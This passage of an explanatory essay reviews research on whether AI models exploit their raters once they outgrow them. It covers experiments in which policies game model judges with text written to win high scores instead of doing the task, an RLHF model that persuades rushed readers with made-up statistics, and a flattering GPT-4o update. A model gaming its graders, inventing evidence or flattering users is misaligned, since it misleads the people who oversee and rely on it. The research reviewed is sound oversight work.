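This remedy still depends on the judge's competence. A judge that commits to its own answer first, and accepts only answers that match it, can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false approval rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. But it also rejects every correct answer that it failed to find. On problems that it solves 93% of the time, it rejects few correct solutions. On problems that it solves 20% of the time, it would reject about 80% of them, and the policy would get almost no reward for being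 better than its judge. For such a judge, it does matter when the policy overtakes it at solving problems, although the harm would come mostly from lost training signal and much less from approved errors.

So the results from judges more capable than their policies are evidence against any theory that policies exploit their raters only after surpassing them. They provide little evidence about what happens after that point. Wang's only judge smaller than its policy solved almost as many problems as the policy did, 58.5% against 61%. The policy took 18 steps to fool it and 17 to fool the 1.5-billion-parameter judge in the table, so there was no sign that the gap mattered. But *h* was already 0.97 in the comparison, which left hardly any room for deeper exploitation, and the small judge also belonged to a different generation of models.

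The judges in Wang's experiment were also easy to exploit. They answered yes or no without reasoning first, and the training did not discourage the policies from drifting far from their starting point. None of the twelve combinations raised average accuracy by more than four points, while rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. Even rewarding correct answers produced no detectable gain for the smaller policy. A policy that can improve so little through honest work is a poor test of whether honest work is the easier way to earn good ratings.

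### Larger judges and judges that reason

Raychev and colleagues moved to creative writing, where no answer key exists, and used judges and policies across a wider range of sizes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on votes for stories on Reddit and treated its preferences as the standard. Smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to imitate those preferences and then supplied the ratings. Some gave a verdict directly, and others reasoned first.

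A policy of 4 billion parameters reached a peak Elo rating of 1488 under the standard with a direct judge of the same size, and 1719 with one of 14 billion parameters. Enlarging a judge can therefore still help when it is already larger than its policy. The gradual-gap and rater-skill accounts both give reason to expect this, but there is no particular reason to expect it from the threshold account, under which ratings work well as long as the judge is ahead of the policy.

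The same study's comparison of four policy sizes is the most suggestive evidence for a decline tied to the policy overtaking its judge. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters kept improving until near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. A policy as large as the judge peaked around step 320, and one twice as large peaked around step 130. From these four runs alone, one could reasonably conclude that the decline starts once the policy reaches the judge's size.

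The direct judges do not fit this pattern. With one that also had 4 billion parameters, the policy twice its size was still improving at step 450, and the policy's average rating over its five best checkpoints was the highest of any combination in the study. The same two sizes gave opposite results, so size relative to the judge cannot by itself determine when a policy starts to decline. A larger policy may also simply learn faster and so reach every stage of training sooner, including the decline.

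The judge's skill does not explain everything either, at least as developers usually measure it. The reasoning judges agreed with the standard more often on a fixed set of stories, yet the direct judges led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers also compared copies of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. A copy that agreed with the standard 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time. People wrote the fixed stories, and a policy in training soon writes stories unlike theirs.

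All these comparisons depend on the 32-billion-parameter model's ratings. When a different, larger model compared a sample of the best stories, it chose those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one of the settings where a direct judge did well, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line, so high ratings from the standard don't rule out writing that would quickly bore a person.

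In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with roughly 120 billion parameters, as the standard for scoring responses to general requests. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained other models, called policies, to score well with those judges. Policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the policies' scores from the standard peaked higher and took longer to fall, but they eventually fell while scores from the training judge approached the maximum.

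Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained on their scores also improved by the standard, slowly at first and then very quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of the most successful policies, they found that it no longer attempted what users asked for. It wrote largely text that led a judge to award a high score. The larger judge still missed this pattern after the researchers repeatedly revised its instructions to warn about it. The same kind of text also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate public benchmark, where a policy of 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% for creative writing as a result, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

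That late, steep rise, in which a small policy fooled much larger judges, is the closest result in these experiments to the sudden changes of 2022. The policy had trained against a small judge rather than the 120-billion-parameter model, but the small judge had learned to reproduce the large one's reasoning and presumably some of its blind spots. As with the robot and its dustbin, the rise began when the policy discovered something that worked.

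In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the policy already produced answers that exploited it by how often the judge accepted those answers. A developer can measure both rates before training. They saw exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. Neither rate directly compares the two models' capability, though capability could still matter indirectly. A stronger policy solves more problems honestly, which should delay exploitation, but it can also produce more varied answers for a judge to misjudge.

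Testing a judge on ordinary outputs misses most of what happens when a policy is trained against it. Liu and colleagues compared two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges that agreed with the standard almost equally well, scoring 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. Only one had learned from examples of the larger model's reasoning. Policies trained on that judge won high scores from the standard by deceiving it, while policies trained on the other deceived only the judge they trained with. No one could have predicted this difference from the agreement scores.

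### How far a model judge can stand in for a person

Laboratory experiments can refute claims about where exploitation of a model judge has to begin, and they have shown useful training continuing for a while after a policy surpassed its judge. But they have not tested policies that are much better than their judges. Even with known answers, Kenton and colleagues' policy finished less than 11 percentage points above its judge's own score, so a theory about models that far exceed their raters could still hold despite that result.

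The results are even harder to apply to human raters. A frozen judge doesn't remember earlier answers, so a policy can repeat one trick thousands of times, while a person would grow suspicious. The failure that GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both missed was obvious to the researchers as soon as they read the outputs. Some of the exploits also worked because a model can mistake text inside an answer for information about how to grade it, which a human rater would seldom do. Experiments with model judges may therefore exaggerate how early and how crudely a policy would exploit a person.

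A policy may also find it easier to fool a judge that resembles it. Kenton and colleagues note that their policy and judge had similar designs and training, unlike a person and a superhuman AI. Zhou's model accepted 65% of its own wrong answers before training and 91% after. The share accepted rose by 15 percentage points when the judge was from Google's Gemma family, and by 9 points when it was from Meta's Llama family. Part of what the policy had learned therefore worked on other models, and part worked only on a judge like itself. These figures don't show how well it would work on a person, who resembles the policy less than either of those judges does.

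According to research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), strong model judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time, but they also tend to favor longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and answers in a particular position. Training a model against such a judge rewards answers that the judge overrates because of these biases, so the judge's disagreements with humans matter more in training than their share of ordinary answers suggests.

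Other differences favor the model judge. It can vote eight times on one solution and read for as long as its developers will pay for, without getting tired or hurried as people do. Charm may also sway people in ways it would not sway a model judging mathematics. Mathematics problems also have final answers, which many other tasks lack. Kenton and colleagues point out that even a coding agent should write code that people can maintain as well as code that passes its tests. Where no fact settles the matter, both human and model judges may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Experiments with answer keys could therefore understate the gap between rated and actual helpfulness on such tasks.

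How closely a model judge resembles a human one does not matter when the actual rater is also a model. If developers use each generation of models to rate the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect they might, these experiments study a small version of that process. The judge's quirks are then part of the danger, because a policy that exploits them misleads its actual rater even if it would not mislead a person.

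## Experiments with human raters

A policy trained against a reward model may learn tricks that raise its score but would not fool a person. Wen and colleagues tested whether the tricks learned in training also work on people. They trained small language models with RLHF, then asked people to check answers from before and after training without telling them which were which.

One task was the three-minute reading test described earlier. A 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for it, and 35 readers with access to the story judged whether the answer was correct. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote Python programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the program on their own test inputs. Participants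 in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions.

The rewards used in training were designed to imitate human judgment. For the stories, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. Programs were rewarded if they passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with two or three simple tests.

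| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of right answers barely changed. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase.

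The model picked the right answer about the story roughly half the time, no better than guessing. When half the answers are right, a rater with an error rate of 50% is at the evaluation crossing. The readers in the second row were close to it, and those in the first row were past it, with an error rate above 50%. If the first-row readers' approvals had been used as a training signal, they would have rewarded wrong answers more often than right ones. Yet the model was still far from the generation crossing, because it did no better than guessing.

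After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. The model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The students were as careful as before, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

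Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and on the full set of program tests. Accuracy improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the imitation rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards caused most of the damage.

### What the model and its reward model could see

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code and found two problems with the story task. Neither reward model received the story when scoring an answer, so its score could reflect only whether an argument sounded right. The policy received the story cut to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. The three researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as having too little information to settle the questions.

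A policy in that position can rarely find the right answer, and its reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so almost the only way to get a higher reward is to argue more convincingly for a guess. When the three researchers repeated the original training, their policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. True accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

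To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers shortened the stories again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the missing text accounts for most of the improvement. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The new model or the new instructions must have prevented that decline, and the researchers did not test which.

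They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often hurried readers would accept the repaired policy's mistakes. Its wrong answers might be even more convincing than the original ones, but there would be fewer of them. Originally, readers accepted about 70% of wrong answers, and about half of all answers were wrong, so roughly 35 in every 100 answers were accepted errors. A policy with 72% accuracy makes 28 errors in 100 answers, so even if readers accepted every one, they would accept fewer errors than before.

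The researchers also left the programming runs unchanged. They inspected the code and found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the policy had limited room for its answer, which may have encouraged dense programs. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That result is now the stronger half of the study, although it is based on only ten students.

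In a reply, the original researchers said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that a hurried person can't check a long text either, that earlier research on weak supervision had also limited what judges could see, and that many training systems shorten texts to save computing power. They said they had built flaws into the rewards but had not intended or rewarded deception of the people who later judged the answers.

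The reply is a reasonable defense of the reward model, although a reader with three minutes can at least search the story for a quotation, which a reward model without the story can't do. It is a weaker defense of shortening the policy's text, because an assistant can read the whole document even when the rater is short of time, and can then often win approval by answering correctly.

The criticism doesn't change the finding that people with three minutes accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it leaves doubt about how often ordinary RLHF would produce a policy like this one. The study shows that people can be misled when they and the reward model have too little information, a situation Lang and colleagues analyzed in theory. It doesn't show what happens when a model surpasses its raters in skill, because this model had little skill at the task and the raters could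 have answered correctly with more time.

### Putting a model between two groups of people

To study models that are better than their raters, an experimenter needs someone who can still tell whether the raters were right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a method for this called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model, using whatever tools and methods the experimenter wants to test. The more capable group judges the result but takes no part in the training.

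Cotra's example was to test whether people without medical training could get GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to give the best medical advice it was capable of. The model had been trained on a lot of medical writing, but also on a lot of nonsense. Doctors could then judge whether the participants had succeeded. One commenter thought that people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. For example, a business owner who hires a lawyer knows what the contract is for but can't judge the drafting, and usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law.

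Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version of this experiment at Anthropic. People chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model while answering either exam questions or questions about a long story under a five-minute limit. The researchers used an answer key instead of experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
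|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers had removed a fifth person from each group for doing so well alone that they were probably not less capable than the model. The participants also learned the right answer after every question, which raters of a superhuman model could not. Their confidence was unreliable too, since the group's combined vote on an exam question was right 81% of the time when it was as confident as the scale allowed.

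The gain may also be weak evidence of people's ability to judge a model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on exam questions, people were right less often when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. They suggested that participants had partly followed a simple rule of giving their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

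A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their score alone is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2% makes *k* about 43%. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions, their score together is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756.

The observed score was 75.4%. The calculation generously assumes that the questions people can't answer are no harder than average for the model, but it shows that people could get this score without any skill at spotting the model's errors. On the story questions, the same rule predicts 72%, about five points below the observed score. On those questions, people could look up the passages the model mentioned, which probably helped.

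A rater who follows this rule contributes only information the model lacks. That contribution shrinks as models learn more and disappears once the model has all the rater's information.

### Newer studies with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on topics that people would know little about. These were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In both of their studies, the participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

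In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterward, which was slightly but significantly worse than the model alone. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

The second study gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. Half also received research suggestions from the model whose answers they were checking. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%. A separate group of ten people, who had the internet but no help from a model, scored 73%.

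The research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened when some of them later worked for a bonus of $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people treated any confirmation of a detail in the model's argument as support for its conclusion. If so, the extra time that would have helped Wen's readers may be less useful to raters without expertise, because they may spend it confirming what they already believe.

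Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is some of the most direct human evidence on what changes when AI becomes better than people at a task, and it suggests that people often can't tell when a more capable system is wrong. However, the systems weren't trained on people's judgments, so the experiments can't show whether that weakness would cause rated and actual helpfulness to diverge.

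Researchers have since applied sandwiching to tasks without a list of possible answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) considers people who want a piece of software but can't fully specify it or check whether it works. An expert who takes no part in the work judges how closely the result matches what the user wanted. This is closer than a quiz to how people use AI models. It also includes a difficulty that quizzes leave out, which is that a rater who can't say what they want will also struggle to notice that they didn't get it.

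### Is a weaker rater the same as a stronger model?

Wen and colleagues limited their raters' time, and Recchia and colleagues chose questions outside their raters' knowledge. Both methods put raters at a disadvantage, as a future model might by surpassing their abilities. Whether these methods are a fair substitute for a more capable model depends on which account of rater exploitation is right.

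If the gradual-gap account is right, lowering the rater's skill by 100 points has the same effect as raising the policy's by 100 points. If the rater-skill account is right, only the change to the rater matters, and if the genuine-improvement account is right, a stronger policy should reduce divergence. An experimenter who weakens the raters and finds more exploitation has evidence about weak raters, but has to assume something like the gradual-gap account to predict the effect of a stronger model from that result.

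The two changes also differ in how many mistakes the policy makes. In the earlier example, the better policy made fewer but subtler mistakes, and approved errors fell from 12 to 8 per 100 answers even though the false approval rate doubled. If rushing the raters doubles that rate instead and the policy stays the same, approved errors rise from 12 to 24. Weakening the rater leaves out the policy's improvement, which the genuine-improvement account depends on.

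Experiments that strengthen the model can still leave out its improved ability to choose the right answer. Recchia and colleagues describe work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued to a judge for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Stronger models won more agreement, so the judges' accuracy fell. If the models had chosen their own answers, the stronger ones would have argued for the right answer more often, and agreeing with them would have misled judges less often.

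A handicap may also miss problems that a superior model would create. A sandwiching experiment can only reveal mistakes that its experts recognize. Cotra contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose best moves even top players probably couldn't recognize as good. Its developers could train it because the rules of Go determine who has won. No such rules would determine whether a model's superhuman advice on running a company was good, and there would be no experts more capable than the model, as sandwiching requires.

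Cotra expected methods that worked in sandwiching experiments to have a good chance of still working once models surpassed human experts. She said she was unsure, and her expectation is itself a prediction about the question in dispute. Success across many tasks, and with experts far more skilled than the raters, would make it more convincing. But someone who expects a threshold at the limit of human expertise could accept all of those results and still expect the method to fail beyond it.

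Failures of supervision are more informative than successes. If people can't supervise a model because they lack expertise that others have, there is little reason to expect them to manage when nobody has it. The experimenter should still check whether more time or information would have removed the problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary how capable their raters were, so their data can't show whether it would have.

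Most of these human studies also leave out training against the human raters. Bowman, Recchia and their colleagues tested how well people judged a fixed model but did not then train it on those judgments. This omission matters because experiments with model judges have shown that a judge can become much worse once a policy trains against it. Wen and colleagues trained their policies against imitations of human judgment, and their human raters saw only the results.

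### Models that out-argue debate champions

Raters may lose the ability to judge a model's answers because the model has become very good at persuasion, even if it knows no more than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with people unusually good at changing minds. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or a model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

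The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising company. In a final experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21 pence.

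The advantage came largely from speed and volume. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with debaters who had since practiced against them. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the conditions this number predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did.

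People could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot, which is close to what a user expresses with a thumbs-up, was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

Persuasion of this kind could make the evaluation crossing happen earlier, because a model that can argue equally well for right and wrong answers may reach it without being better than the rater at the underlying task. Answers that make more claims are also harder to check. Suppose a rater has time to check 12 claims, chosen at random, and an answer contains one false claim. The rater will certainly check the false claim if the answer makes 12 claims, but the chance falls to 12/37, or about 32%, if it makes 37.

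The experiments don't show that training on ratings selects for the ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade people with a strategy that earlier research had found effective, so the results show how persuasive the models can be when instructed. The researchers did not compare models before and after RLHF, and a model could have learned to argue from the many arguments in its pre-training text.

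Training would select for persuasion only if persuasive answers earned higher ratings than the model's other answers. That is plausible when a rater judges an essay on public policy, but much less so when the rater can check the answer by running a program. Even on policy questions, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, so ratings based on persuasion would favor answers with more claims, whether or not they were true. Accuracy might then suffer because inventing a claim is easier than finding a true one, but the experiments did not test that.

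The participants also had a different task from raters. They were giving their opinion of a policy, and nobody paid them to find errors or gave them the tools to look. The models' influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on a new decision to give was no longer detectable. This fading would offer little protection in training, where a rater scores an answer within minutes of reading it and the model learns from that score even if the rater later has second thoughts.

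## What deployed systems show, and where models already outperform people

Doubts about early evidence assume that models are still less capable than their raters in most fields. Hubinger accepted something like this in November 2025, while Barak thought by March 2026 that models had arguably outgrown human supervision at scale. As of December 2026, models have surpassed their raters at producing work in several fields, though it is harder to tell where they have surpassed them at evaluating it.

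| Field | Do models outperform people at the task? | Can people still judge the result? | Where does the training signal come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Yes, against individual generalists, mostly in simulations | Yes once the true diagnosis is known, less surely before | Probably a mixture of known answers and ratings |
| Peer review | Yes, according to blind judges | They can check a criticism, but may not notice a missing one | General training, with no measure of whether papers improve |
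| Research mathematics | Yes, on many problems | Often slowly, but a proof checker can do it for them | Known answers and proof checkers, where developers use them |
| Software | Yes, on many well-specified tasks | Yes for small changes, less reliably for whole systems | Largely automated tests, plus ratings |

### Medicine

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. The panel decides what to ask a patient, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Most earlier medical AI took in all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

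MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The study did not include teams of specialists, so it shows a generation crossing only for doctors working alone.

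*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and asks another model, the gatekeeper, for more. The gatekeeper has the full case file but reveals only the findings it is asked for. If someone orders a test the published case doesn't mention, it invents a plausible result. OpenAI's o3 model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

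Because there is a published diagnosis to check against, these scores measure actual helpfulness fairly directly, even though the judge is a model. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was lower for the AI system's diagnoses than for human ones (0.70 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but five disagreements are too few to show that AI diagnoses are harder to mark.

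Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency-room cases from a Boston hospital.

None of this shows whether doctors could judge the diagnoses without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a doctor approved a diagnosis only after reaching it independently. On the very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83 times in 100 and the physicians 36 times, so such a doctor would reject at least 47 of the system's 83 correct diagnoses, or 57%. On the typical cases, the doctor would reject at least 41%. Training on those verdicts would remove much of the model's ability to make correct diagnoses that the doctor couldn't.

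Real doctors would do better than that, because they can read about a suggested disease and order a test to confirm it. A rare infection may be almost impossible to think of but easy to confirm from a blood sample. The evaluation crossing could therefore come much later than the generation crossing for diseases with a decisive test. The gap could be small for diseases that doctors diagnose by weighing ambiguous symptoms.

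This medical evidence has limited bearing on the dispute because nobody trained MAI-DxO on ratings from the physicians it outperformed. Most of the system's advantage in the 2025 version came from the general model inside it. With a simple prompt, o3 scored 78.6%, compared with 85.5% for the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 20% for physicians. The result shows that models already outperform physicians at some diagnostic work, but not what happens when a model keeps learning from raters it has surpassed.

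A planned hospital study may not show this either. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of patients with independent assessments by physicians. If the two disagree, the researchers will need a later outcome, such as a biopsy result or the patient's recovery, to tell which was right.

### Peer review

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tested AI on reviewing papers, which is itself a form of rating. They used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to write constructive comments. Of the 74 paper authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality.

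Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and the other with a prompt written for an AI agent and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, then compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

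A preference for one review over another is still a rating. The researchers took reasonable precautions, such as rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 merely preferred that style. They also wrote the agent's prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to raise the scores, so the reviews are unlikely to have exploited errors peculiar to this judge. A preference that the judge shares with the reviewing model, and perhaps with editors, would be harder to rule out.

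The lower rate of incorrect claims comes closer to measuring actual helpfulness, because claims can be checked against the manuscript. However, the rate does not count flaws that the reviewer missed. An author can check a claim that a regression omits an important variable, but when a reviewer misses a fatal flaw, the review looks just like a review of a sound paper. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, which would have covered both incorrect claims and missed flaws.

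Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite one at a cardiology journal, where two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The two studies used different models and different human reviewers, so their results don't show a trend.

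If models now review papers better than experts do, they may also be better raters of research. Developers could then use models to review research written by AI, which could postpone the point at which the models writing it surpass their raters. But developers would still need a way to find the flaws that the reviewing model misses, and human experts might not find them, since they would be weaker reviewers than the model.

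### Research mathematics

In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. So they are better at finding proofs than most mathematicians and, for some problems, better than all of them.

Mathematicians can often follow a proof they could not have found, but checking a long one may take months, and they may still make a mistake. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. The clearest sign of an evaluation crossing in mathematics would be an AI proof that experts accepted and later found wrong. There is no well-known case so far, but most of the important AI proofs are less than a year old, so errors in them may not have been found yet.

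Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean instead of relying on their own reading. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the rules. Unless that program has bugs, the false approval rate *f* is zero, however clever the author is. In the notation of *Rate or Fate?*, *J* is then 1 − *g*, which is positive as long as the checker accepts some of the right answers. *J* doesn't depend on the mathematicians' competence, so a policy can surpass all of them without any evaluation crossing.

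The checker does not establish that a formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a model has to prove that every number of a certain kind is even, but someone has carelessly defined the kind so that no number belongs to it. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. People also have to judge whether a theorem matters and whether its proof explains anything, and a model trained on those judgments would again be learning from raters.

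Mathematics is the clearest example of models surpassing people, but it is one of the poorest sources of evidence about ratings. The threshold and genuine-improvement accounts both predict good results when a proof checker supplies the reward, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This problem probably extends to other fields, because without an exact standard it is harder for developers to train a model past its raters and for outsiders to show that it has passed them. The fields where models have most visibly surpassed their raters will therefore tend to be those where training depended least on raters.

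### Software

Coding agents now outperform most programmers on many clearly specified tasks. Much of their training signal comes from automated tests, which check the same behavior however capable the agent becomes but can be incomplete from the start. *SpecBench* found that agents with near-perfect scores on visible tests still scored lower on hidden ones.

People can usually judge a short change to a program by reading it and running it. They are much less reliable on a large code base, where, as Leike observed, they struggle to find subtle bugs without help. They also can't tell whether a program is easy to maintain until someone tries to change it, perhaps a year after the rater approved it. Software contains tasks on both sides of the evaluation crossing, sometimes within one project. For example, a user can see that a button works but not that the program stores passwords insecurely.

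### Ratings that misled people early

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more flattering. OpenAI wrote that the reward based on users' votes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model had not become too sophisticated for people to judge, since anyone else reading the conversation could have seen the flattery, and many people noticed it within days. This is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold account, in which rated and actual helpfulness diverge only once models surpass their raters.

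A thumbs-up records only that a user liked a reply at that moment, and people can like praise without considering whether it is accurate. The episode fits the rater-skill account, or Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who lack information, better than an account based on the capability gap.

A defender of the threshold account could instead make a weaker claim, that ratings can fail at any time but people can notice and reverse the failure only while they can still judge the outputs. OpenAI's quick withdrawal is consistent with that claim. But the weaker claim no longer implies that divergence is near zero before the threshold, so it gives no assurance that good early ratings reflect actual helpfulness.

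Programmers misjudged an AI tool's usefulness in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

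These developers knew their projects far better than the models did, so their error didn't come from the models having surpassed them. They could inspect the code, but they couldn't observe how long the task would have taken without AI. They also rated the tool's effect on their speed rather than its answers, and nobody trained the tool on their estimates. The trial shows that rated and actual helpfulness can differ greatly well before models surpass their raters. It doesn't show divergence, because that would require the difference to grow.

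METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to save time. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with it and new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. If developers still believed they were saving about 20% of their time, the gap between believed and measured savings would have nearly closed for the first group because the tools had improved, as the genuine-improvement account predicts.

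But in the follow-up, many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, so they left those tasks out of the experiment. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates and decided to redesign the study. Other attempts to measure actual helpfulness will face the same problem. The most direct way to learn whether people are right to value a tool is to compare work done with and without it, but the more they value it, the harder it is to find people who will work without it.

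### Sensitivity to the grader during one training run

A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

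The method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behavior and the developer or users prefer the opposite. Train a copy of the model on them.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

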